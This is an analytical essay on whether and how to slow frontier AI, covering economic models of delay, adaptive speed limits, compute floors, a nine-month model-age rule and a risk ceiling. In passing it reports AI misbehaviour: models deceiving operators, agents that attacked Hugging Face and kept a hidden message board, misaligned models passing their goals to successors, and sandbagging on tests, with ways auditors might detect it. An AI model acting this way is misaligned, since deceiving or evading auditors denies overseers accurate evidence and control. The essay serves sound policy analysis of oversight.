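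*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! that popularises Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, concludes that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all". That goes well beyond their paper, whose main result concerns an acceleration of technology as a whole. Speeding up AI alone could bring dangerous capabilities forward without bringing forward the defences against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve with calendar time, however fast technology moves, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Treaties and trained inspectors also depend on calendar time, so the model can support pacing AI as well as speeding up growth.

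The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high, which is compatible with pacing. Its main results assume that governments choose safety policy well, and the paper says its findings are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

### Counting future generations

For people who do not yet exist, a delay of a few years in AI matters little compared with human extinction, which would prevent them from ever living. If the future holds a million equally good years, a one-year delay loses a millionth of its value. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on this view.

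The remaining reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise humanity's chance of survival by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it. Bostrom's equation gives much longer waits if we replace the individual death rate with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1% a year for these other dangers, and assume no further danger after a successful launch. If the starting risk from AGI is 20% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 29 years. If the other dangers amount to 1% a year, it is about eight years.

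Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival have reason to take bigger gambles, so a developer may want to launch earlier than is best for humanity.

Jones finds that concern for future generations can justify accepting more risk from AI as well as less. With *γ* at 2, giving later generations much more weight lowers the acceptable risk of an AI that brings infinite consumption from 7% to 3%. If that AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer and, in this model, the population grows faster forever. This increase depends on counting a larger population as better and on having no chance to wait. If waiting is possible, future generations have a strong interest in a safer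 start, because they can still have the longer lives if the AI comes later.

### New powers over research and computing

A lasting limit on AI requires someone to watch developers and stop those who break it. More people may need watching as training gets cheaper, and Carlsmith points out that any computing power that escapes the limit becomes more dangerous over time. Suppose better methods halve the chips needed for a given capability every year. A regulator banning that capability would have to cut permitted compute to a thirty-second of its original level within five years. By then it might have to inspect universities and ordinary firms as well as a few giant data centres. Watching research itself would be harder and more intrusive. A speed limit eases this problem because the permitted capability rises too, so the compute limit need not fall as fast.

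Bostrom warns that the system for enforcing a pause could make a totalitarian future more likely. An exemption for national security could also move AI research from companies to the military, where the public would see less of it and leaders might find it easier to use AI in a coup. Carlsmith is most concerned that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. An international body that let safe projects continue might need access to their methods, and sharing those methods could push countries towards a single joint project. He also worries that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

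These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to work on safety, because that needs no new enforcement body and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but gives officials more power. A worldwide ban could prevent secret military projects if inspections worked, but if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere.

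### Rules that favour incumbents

The companies that know most about frontier AI also gain most from writing its rules. A $20 million yearly audit takes 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% at one with $100 million. Exempting smaller companies solves much of that problem, but the speed limit can also protect the leaders. If every company may improve its best model by the same amount each year, rivals can't catch up with the leader. They can if the limit applies only to the highest level anyone may reach, but the leaders then have less reason to support it.

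In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the call for pacing as sincere worry mixed with self-interest and elitism. He argues that every group has both good and harmful motives, so it is a mistake to look for the right group to control AI. Even so, a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

### When a temporary brake becomes permanent

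Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. Each time the date for resuming arrives, the immediate danger may seem more important than distant benefits, so officials postpone again. He compares them to a swimmer who keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. Even as the decision-makers change, they may always be people healthy enough to prefer waiting. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion could keep postponing.

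An expiry date would make the limit less likely to become permanent, because supporters would have to win a new vote to keep it. But a divided legislature might let the limit lapse just when AI was becoming most dangerous. Lawmakers could reduce both dangers by stating in advance what evidence would justify an extension. A speed limit is also less likely than a full stop to become a permanent ban, since it allows progress from the start, but officials could still tighten it until little progress remained.

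### When restraint is worth these costs

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, accepts that restraint can do more harm than good. But he argues that anyone who admits there are realistic cases in which humanity would not survive without restraint, and still rejects it in all of them, is in effect saying "our plan is to die". He therefore finds the case quite strong for "building the brakes", or creating the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence shows a need for it. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably use a good deal of restraint, even counting the benefits it would postpone. In his view, the hard questions are whether real governments could exercise restraint and whether the forms they could manage would be desirable.

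This argument supports preparing to slow down more strongly than it supports slowing down today. Preparation has risks too, because an enforcement agency can misuse its powers before anyone declares an emergency. But preparation lets the length of a delay depend on evidence. Bostrom considers a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is, and compares a fixed launch date with a policy that responds to safety tests. In one scenario, the test-based policy delays the launch by an average of a year and a half and lowers the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. By his measure, people are better off under the test-based policy in both cases, but only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

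## Choosing a speed while the dangers are still unknown

A regulator who sets a speed limit for AI has to choose it before anyone knows how dangerous AI will become. Expert opinion gives little guidance. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of estimates for AI's worst risks differed by a factor of about 100. Economists have nonetheless worked out ways to choose a speed, and their answers depend mainly on how people will learn more about the dangers and whether they can undo a mistake.

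### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

People learn by waiting when a technology stays at one level long enough for researchers to study it or for side effects to appear. They learn by doing when developers build a more capable version, or more people use the existing one, and everyone sees what happens.

Waiting means that people go without the technology's benefits in the meantime. Going ahead brings those benefits at once, but if the technology is dangerous, people find that out through damage that may be permanent. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its customers, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build one.

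As a hypothetical example, suppose a technology has a 0.8 probability of being safe and a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. Full deployment gains 10 if it is safe and loses 30 if it is dangerous, and nobody can undo it. The expected value of deploying it now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

The regulator could instead wait a year, which lowers the value of everything that follows by 20%. If the technology is dangerous, a year of study reveals this with probability *q*, and the regulator then cancels the deployment. Waiting is worth

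*0.8 × [0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 30] = 1.6 + 4.8q*

This is more than 2 once *q* exceeds about 0.08. A year of research therefore pays for itself even if it has only one chance in twelve of exposing a danger. Shorter delays need even less:

| Delay | Loss of value from waiting | Chance of exposing a danger that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | 5.4% | 1.9% |
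| 1 year | 20% | 8.3% |

Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, and Amodei recommends that legislation start with a wait of at most 90 days. The example suggests that such waits are easy to justify if staff use them to look for dangers and will act on what they find.

But the result depends on the starting estimate. If a regulator put the chance of danger at 0.2% instead of 20%, acting now would be worth 9.92 and waiting a year at most 7.98, even if study were certain to reveal the danger. The hundredfold disagreement among experts is therefore large enough to reverse the decision.

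Reversibility matters just as much. Suppose the chance of danger is again 20%, but full use would reveal any danger early enough to limit the loss to 3. Acting now would then be worth 7.4, while waiting would be worth at most 6.4.

As a compromise, the regulator might allow a small trial, with a tenth of the deployment now and the rest a year later unless the trial exposes a danger. If gains and losses are proportional to scale, this is worth *1.64 + 4.32q*, where *q* is the chance of exposing a danger. A trial with a 50% chance of exposing a danger is therefore worth 3.8, while a year of study with a 10% chance is worth 2.08. But if a small trial of a dangerous system could cause the whole loss of 30, the trial would be worth only 0.56, whatever it revealed. An AI might escape human control from a single laboratory, so limiting its use does not guarantee that the damage will be small.

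### Why adoption should be gradual

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which it does lasting damage wherever firms still use it. Some sectors could then switch back, but others could not. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

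A sector should switch once

*yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × lasting loss*

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck. As *μ* falls and the new technology improves, more sectors pass this test, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If every sector switched at once, a disaster would leave many of them stuck. The best path therefore starts slowly and usually speeds up once society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

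In their numerical example, the chance of danger starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Their formula gives these approximate dates for the best path:

| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | 18 years | 9 years |
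| Half have switched | 35 years | 48 years |
| All have switched | 43 years | 59 years |

A technology that improves faster becomes useful sooner, so its adoption starts earlier, but it takes longer to spread through the whole economy. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector stuck with it would suffer harm that also grew faster. Another is that faster growth makes the distant benefits so large that a short delay hardly reduces their total value.

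The size of this effect depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Future losses count for 4% less each year, so a loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a total value of about 71 times its first-year amount, compared with 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The model breaks down when growth reaches 4%, well below the 10% that Jones considers for advanced AI.

The result also reverses if the damage stays constant as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman find in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that adoption should then be faster when improvement is faster. But they argue that many of the feared harms from AI grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a model that finds more software flaws can help an attacker do more damage.

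These dates are no guide to the timing of a takeoff. In the example, a year without a disaster lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 19.2%, and an 18-month takeoff without one would lower it to 18.8%. Society learns almost nothing by watching for a disaster over such short periods, so a slowdown needs research that can expose dangers before they cause harm.

Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly, because others bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-written disinformation even if it harmed democracy. A single tax on AI use would slow adoption in every sector but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until society has learned more about the dangers.

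### An adaptive speed limit

Most supporters of pacing want to slow frontier development. The people in Acemoglu and Lensman's model learn only by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in a model that covers development as well as deployment. A developer can raise the level of its technology but cannot lower it. It may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

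An adaptive speed limit caps how far the technology may advance by each date, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. The developer may advance up to the cap without paying anything. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the project itself, given what it knows and expects to learn.

Suppose capability starts at zero on a made-up scale, and the regulator caps it at 10 points for the first year. If tests find no serious problem, the regulator might raise the cap to 25 for the second year. If tests find that the model deceives its operators, the regulator might keep the cap at 10, which would be a pause, or a speed limit of zero.

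Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives the regulator a better worst case than the speed limit. They judge each rule by the most harmful combination of what the developer might learn and what it might want. If the developer knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than by controlling the project directly, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that. Under the speed limit, the developer's extra knowledge can only help. A developer that stays below the limit may have found a problem or may want to keep its options open. Since the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, society also benefits when the developer prefers to go slower.

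The regulator therefore doesn't need to know everything the developer knows, but it still needs its own estimates of the danger and of what each level is worth, which the proof does not supply. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

Altman made a similar proposal on 30 November. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. The limits would rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. Anthropic's 14-day wait is simpler, but its length does not depend on what the company finds.

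### Why a cap protects better than a tax

A regulator could instead tax each advance and let the developer decide whether to pay. Suppose one more step gains the developer and society 10 each if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the developer loses 10 and society loses 40. The developer wants to continue when it is more than 50% sure of safety, while society would want it to be at least 80% sure. A tax of 6 per step raises the developer's threshold to 80%, matching society's.

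Suppose a later step, with a more powerful system, would cause society a loss of 90 if the technology were dangerous. Society would want to be 90% sure that the technology was safe, but a developer that was 85% sure would still pay the tax and continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for cases like this, where the developer is confident enough to continue but society would stop if it held the same belief.

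In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a long run without bad news can keep a developer in this state. Each advance that causes no disaster makes the developer a little more confident, just enough to justify another. In some of their examples, society's possible loss without regulation has no limit. A tax at a constant rate doesn't fix this problem, but a tax that rises steeply enough makes the developer stop. A cap is the extreme case of such a tax, because no payment allows the developer to exceed it.

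Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find another problem with taxes. The right tax depends on how dangerous developers believe their products to be, which the regulator cannot observe. More generally, as Gan notes, every pacing rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A cap fixes how far developers may go but not how much this costs them, and a tax does the opposite. When an advance could cause irreversible harm, it makes sense to use a cap and accept the uncertain cost.

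That downside can be large. A cap also stops a developer that has excellent evidence of safety, because a careless developer could claim to have the same evidence. Embedded evaluators could help the regulator tell the two apart and raise the limit sooner.

### Would the regulator keep to it?

A speed limit works less well if developers expect the regulator to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

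Other rules can offer the same guarantee by setting the same limits and paying the developer as it advances towards them. But the regulator would later want to cancel the remaining payments, because without them the developer would be more willing to stop early. A speed limit without payments avoids this temptation.

The theorem assumes that the regulator's goals never change, so an election could still undo a limit by bringing in a government that cares less about the danger. President Trump, for example, revoked the reporting duties his predecessor had imposed, and he needed no new evidence about AI to do so.

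### Time to build institutions

Delay can also make a dangerous technology safer, because engineers may find a fix or a legislature may create an agency that prevents its misuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model by giving a harmful technology some chance of becoming safe in each period. The regulator accounts for this chance in calculating the speed limit, and both theorems still hold.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a year's study reveals nothing, but new safeguards have a probability *m* of making a dangerous technology safe before deployment. Waiting is then worth *1.6 + 6.4m*, so it beats acting now once *m* exceeds about 6%. A fix is worth more than a warning because a warning only lets people avoid the loss of 30, while a fix also lets them gain the 10.

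The extension assumes that harms do not become easier to fix as the technology advances, which favours slowing down early. The AI Futures Project would save more of the delay for later because it expects more capable AI to help with alignment and governance, a possibility the extension does not cover.

### Unseen progress, competitors and rivals abroad

In the model, the regulator always knows the level of the technology. In practice, the best systems may be unreleased, and experts with full access to Anthropic's data still disagreed months later about whether its models had crossed a threshold. Suppose capability rises by 2 points a month and the regulator's measurements are three months old. The frontier is then 6 points above the last measurement, or 12 points if the rate of progress doubles. A regulator would have to set the limit low enough to allow for this error.

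The model also has only one developer. If there were several, a company that found a worrying result might advance to the limit anyway because its competitors would. The limit could still hold, but society would no longer benefit from a cautious developer choosing to stay below it.

A foreign developer outside the regulator's control causes a larger problem. Suppose a year's study has a 50% chance of exposing a danger, which makes waiting worth 4 in the original example, and a rival abroad has probability *r* of deploying the same technology by the end of that year. If the country that waited would then share any losses but receive none of the gains, waiting is worth *4 − 8.8r*. Acting now is better for that country once *r* exceeds about 0.23.

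*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies when firms should adopt AI, argues that waiting is a genuine option only if the right to act later is credible and the possible loss is limited. A rival can weaken that right, and a loss of control over AI could remove the limit on losses.

Developers may also find ways around the rules. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies but warns that it can lead to workarounds or a backlash. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer cannot move its research abroad or hide part of it.

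### Learning from use

Many developers object that they learn the most important safety lessons only when people use their systems. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Altman said that the only way to deal with the risks is to "ship product and learn". OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment and says, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that it makes the next system safe by learning from the current one.

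Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the economic version of this argument. Suppose a system brings benefits of 1 a year but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 a year. Its first year of use loses 0.2 on average. If that year reveals whether the system is harmful, the regulator can withdraw a harmful one and keep a safe one. The second year is then worth 0.7 on average, or 0.63 after a 10% discount, which more than makes up for the first year's loss. If nobody could withdraw the system, the second year would also bring an average loss, and it would be better not to start using it.

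Gans compares this kind of learning with "lab learning", in which time and research reveal harms without any use by the public. The table shows how each kind affects the best rate of early adoption, compared with no learning.

| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for optimists; can be faster for pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

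Optimists here are regulators who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and pessimists are those who would not. A pessimist may allow some early use because it could provide the evidence that would change their mind.

Gans's argument is strong for harms that depend on how people respond. A laboratory test may show that students can cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools will change their teaching over several years. A rule that kept chatbots out of schools until researchers knew this might never be lifted. Gans has such harms in mind, along with job losses and misinformation, and treats catastrophic risk as mainly a concern about more advanced AI.

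An article in Lawfare adds that early regulation can cut learning short, and that regulatory mistakes can last long after the technology has changed. Even Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because developers have since learned a great deal from larger models without causing significant harm. They made that judgment in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

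OpenAI's experience supports learning about a model's dangers from its use but gives little reason to hurry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI then paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and restored limited access. The company needed real use to find these failures, but a small group of users was enough.

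Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a similar procedure. A regulator either approves a system or requires a test with a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator allows wider release or withdraws the system. They see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of such testing. An adaptive speed limit also allows these tests, since developers can experiment freely below the maximum. But a test protects the public only if the system is safe enough to test, and regulators may have to judge that for the most capable models before any employee uses them.

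## Ways to slow a frontier developer, and how each can fail

In August 2026, a week after the July statement, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow American AI companies. A pause would temporarily stop frontier development. Compute floors would reserve most of a company's chips for customers and safety research. An age rule would keep the newest models out of AI research, and a risk ceiling would cap the risk a company may create each month. The group drew up the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. It would begin with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then adopt either the floors or the age rule, and work towards the risk ceiling.

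### A pause with all chips serving customers

During the pause, a company may use its compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. It may not run experiments or train models, even ones it never plans to release. The limit takes effect immediately, whatever capability level the company has reached.

Auditors from the government or an independent organisation would work inside the company with the same access as privileged employees. Their job would be fairly simple, because any use of a chip to train or improve a model would break the rule. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient.

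A company that expected the pause could generate training data in advance. During the pause, its researchers could still find ways to run models more cheaply. A less honest company could pass its research to a friendly customer, who would use the model to produce and grade training data and then sell the results back. The AI Futures Project would therefore also forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customer use.

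The group regards the pause as a stopgap. It halts safety research that needs chips, and its effect fades once it ends. In Gan's scenario, a developer pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff, then uses its accumulated chips to catch up so quickly that the takeoff ends only 5.2 months late.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a slowdown today with little preparation, but a legal critique on the project's blog disagrees. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial resources, but its purpose is to make factories produce more. Nobody has used such a law to slow a technology, and a court could count that against the government. Writing a formal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, after which a single district judge could suspend it. An 18-month takeoff might be over by then, so the government would be much safer with a law Congress had passed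 for this purpose.

### Compute floors

Compute floors let development continue with far fewer chips. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The company could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to non-profit researchers.

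Embedded auditors would again check how the company uses its chips. They can identify customer use fairly easily, but safety research is harder to verify because most AI research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far more about its research than an auditor does. The group's solution is to have the company publish whatever it claims as safety research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for all of the compute and share the results with its competitors. The auditors would mainly have to check that it had published everything.

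Requiring publication makes some safety research less useful. Researchers want to experiment on the company's best model with its real software, but the company won't use that software if it then has to publish it. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for material such as code that reveals a model's design, and auditors could approve others case by case. But these exceptions are the obvious place to hide capability research. The group would therefore start with a safety floor of 5%, which would do little harm even if the company used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked.

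A safety floor, which requires developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety, might not slow anyone down without a similar floor for serving customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for commercial leadership, each of which normally spends half of its compute on capability research. If the government made each of them spend 25% on safety, they would raise capability research to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 53.6%, but faster capability research would cancel part of the benefit of the safety spending. The model probably exaggerates this response because it leaves out income from customers, and a customer floor would prevent it.

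### The arithmetic of research shares

Cutting a company's research compute slows its research less than proportionally. In Gan's scenario, the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. Compute doubles every six months, so a company that keeps the same share for research quadruples its research compute each year and doubles its research speed.

Let *x₀* be the usual research share of 50% and *T₀* the usual takeoff of 18 months. If a company keeps to a smaller share *x* throughout, the takeoff lasts *T* months, where

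*e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^½ × (e^(γT₀) − 1)*

Here *γ* is *ln 2/12*, the monthly growth rate of research capacity, and *e^(γt) − 1* is proportional to the capacity a company has accumulated by month *t*. A company with a smaller share must accumulate the same total to finish the takeoff, but it adds less each month by a factor of *(x₀/x)^½*.

At full speed, *e^(γT₀)* is 2^1.5, or 2.83, so the bracket is 1.83. The effect of halving the research share to 25% follows in three steps:

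1. The square root of 50/25 is 1.41, and 1.41 × 1.83 = 2.59.
2. Adding 1 gives 3.59, which is 2 to the power of 1.84.
3. Research capacity doubles once a year, so the takeoff lasts 1.84 years, or 22.1 months.

Halving research compute therefore lengthens the takeoff by only about four months. Cutting it to 7.7% stretches the takeoff to 30 months, and doubling the original length to 36 months would require a cut to 3.4%. The 5% that the floors leave would give 33 months, but the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, which shortens the takeoff to 28 months.

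Part of the reason is diminishing returns, since a company with a quarter of the compute still works at half the speed. Growth in compute further reduces the effect of the cut. After 16 months, a company held to 7.7% has as much research compute as it had at the beginning with its full 50%. If its stock of chips did not grow, and a full-speed takeoff still lasted 18 months, the same cut would extend it to 46 months instead of 30.

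A company could also respond by building data centres faster, because a fixed share of a larger stock gives it more compute for research. The regulator could prevent this by limiting the amount of research compute instead of the share. If that amount were frozen at its level when the takeoff began, the takeoff would last about 32 months by the formula's logic, without an initial cut in research compute. The permitted share would then halve every six months as the company's stock grew, so the limit would tighten just as development became most dangerous.

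### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project's alternative to compute floors would let a company use a model to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much shorter version of the same idea.

Customers could use a new model during those nine months, so the public would often get it before the company's own researchers did. The rule would also delay a misaligned model's first chance to sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

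To enforce the rule, auditors have to inspect what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Asking the newest model to fix the payroll system clearly doesn't break the rule, but asking it to speed up software that also runs experiments may. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference, perhaps with help from AI systems whose memories they erase afterwards to protect company secrets. It would like to exempt testing and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A company might also try to get around the rule by improving an old model in small steps and arguing that the model's training had finished long ago.

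The rule has little effect while progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. Its effect is greatest in a fast takeoff. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule and expect to lose little.

The table compares the limits in Gan's scenario, using figures calculated from his equations. The last column covers the upper half of the capability range, which accounts for three quarters of the danger when development runs at full speed.

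| Limit | Whole takeoff | Time in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause at the start | 23.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Research share of 25% | 22.1 months | 3.3 months |
| Research share of 7.7% | 30.0 months | 3.8 months |
| Nine-month rule | 25.6 months | 6.0 months |
| Research compute frozen at its starting amount | 31.7 months | 7.6 months |

Cutting the research share to 7.7% adds a year, but only about one month of that falls in the upper half. The nine-month rule adds less than eight months, about three of them in the upper half. An early pause leaves society less time in the upper half than having no limit.

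Time in the upper half helps only if people use it well, because each month with a dangerous model adds state risk. To delay the takeoff by a year, the age rule would have to exclude models less than 21 months old. In Gan's scenario, that delay would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, and lower it by only 6.8 points if the research were as productive as he assumes. The age rule doesn't move any chips to safety research, so it works better with a safety floor.

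### A ceiling on risk

The speed of progress matters mainly because it brings danger, and the AI Futures Project would eventually limit the danger directly. In its example, a company would be allowed to cause an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of about 1% a month. The limit would be higher in some months than in others, because the early part of a takeoff is probably safer than the end.

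Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors would have to judge plans in advance, because a failure could be irreversible. A company whose estimated risk was above the ceiling could slow down, withdraw a model or make its systems safer.

That choice is the main attraction of a risk ceiling. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, compute floors would let the company keep using it, while a risk ceiling would push the company to withdraw it until researchers had a remedy. A ceiling also gives companies a reason to agree on designs that are safer but ten times less efficient. However, it has little effect on safe systems, and it starts to constrain developers late. In Gan's scenario, a developer at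 full speed first exceeds the ceiling after 13 months.

A limit of 1% risk of catastrophe a month is still very permissive. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The risk also adds up across companies and months, so three companies that each caused a 1% risk every month would together create a 42% chance of catastrophe within 18 months and 59% within 30. Gan points out that a risk budget for the whole takeoff would limit the total directly.

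The weak point is the assessors' judgment. A company can press them for a lower figure or withhold worrying evidence, and sometimes the company itself lacks that evidence. As thezvi notes, OpenAI discovered its agents' message board only after the attack on Hugging Face, so an assessor who relied on what the company knew beforehand would have missed it. METR has examined several companies from the inside, but it gives no numerical estimate of the danger in its risk report.

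A government could also abuse the system by demanding a high estimate for a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be harder to prove than favouritism over compute floors, because counting chips leaves less room for opinion. It worries too that assessors would reward companies for lowering next month's risk and overlook slow research that might matter more later.

### Fixed shares or fixed risk

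A rule that fixes how a company divides its chips also fixes how fast capability rises, so a government knows roughly how much delay it is choosing, but not how much safety it will get, which depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A risk ceiling instead fixes the monthly danger and leaves the delay uncertain.

Gan compares floors that leave 7.7% of compute for capability research with a ceiling. Both cause the same 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as he assumes. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row of the table.

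| Productivity of safety research | Delay with floors | Change in risk with floors | Delay with ceiling | Change in risk with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | −59 points | 12 months | −11 points |
| Half | 12 months | −35 points | 25 months | +7 points |
| A quarter | 12 months | −15 points | 52 months | +20 points |

If safety research is weak, a developer under the ceiling must wait a long time before it can safely advance. The risk it accumulates while waiting just below the ceiling can exceed the risk it would have faced at full speed.

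The rise in risk depends on how Gan sets up the comparison. If each model is as dangerous as before and only research productivity is halved, the risk is 93.5% at full speed and 88.1% under the ceiling. But the delay is then almost 33 months, so under either assumption it is too long for a country with a one-year lead.

The table overstates the advantage of floors, because floors take chips from customers for safety research, while Gan's version of the ceiling slows the company down and leaves customers their usual share. Moving those chips to safety research would lower the risk by 29 points even without any delay, so a ceiling that also moved them would do better than the one in the table.

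The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its four options. But a country that can delay development by only about a year has good reason to start with floors, because it can predict how much delay they will cause. It could move to a ceiling once assessors had some experience and an international agreement had made longer delays possible.

### Measuring capability, and how to game it

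Regulators need to know how fast capabilities are rising so they can adjust the floors. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring this with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on AI research skills. Auditors would also run it on unreleased models, and some of the tests would be secret so companies could not prepare for them.

Under a speed limit, a company may want its model to score low on tests of research skill. It could train the model to do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. To detect this, auditors can give the model a little extra training on the same kind of task. If the model already has the skill, it should improve suspiciously fast. Auditors can also have AI systems search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to fail. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods would probably expose sandbagging.

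Test results can also be distorted without any deception by the model. A model often does better with more time to think, better tools or help from other agents, so a company could let auditors test it in a basic set-up and give its own researchers a better one. An average can also hide a large gain in the skill that matters most. If an index averages ten skills and one rises by 30 points while the others stay the same, the index rises by only three.

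Floors are fairly robust to these problems because auditors can enforce them by counting chips, even when nobody trusts the test scores. A bad measurement would still leave the floors too loose or too strict. A direct cap on capability can't be enforced this way, so an undetected error in the score would let a company exceed it.

### Limits on training compute

Before 2026, most proposals for slowing AI would have limited the compute used to train a model. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping the total computation that goes into a model at 10^27 arithmetic operations, more than any model had used when he wrote. He would also limit a running system to 10^20 operations a second, so that it could not think too fast for people to control. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, so his cap is closer to a ban than to pacing. A cap that rose on a fixed schedule would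 pace progress instead.

Compute is easier to control than software because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Aguirre notes that much of the enforcement could be built into the chips. They could report their location, block connections to unapproved chips or stop working when a licence expired.

Aguirre also acknowledges that a fixed cap would weaken over time. He treats compute as only a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. One study found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If training methods for the best general models improved at that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about a sixteenth as many in three years. Developers could then build much more capable models under the same cap.

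In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof raises a different objection, that a cap on single training runs would leave experiments and other research almost untouched. According to one estimate, final training runs took only about a tenth of one leading company's research compute in one year. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research, which lead to better methods. A cap would also miss improvements that come from letting a finished model think for longer.

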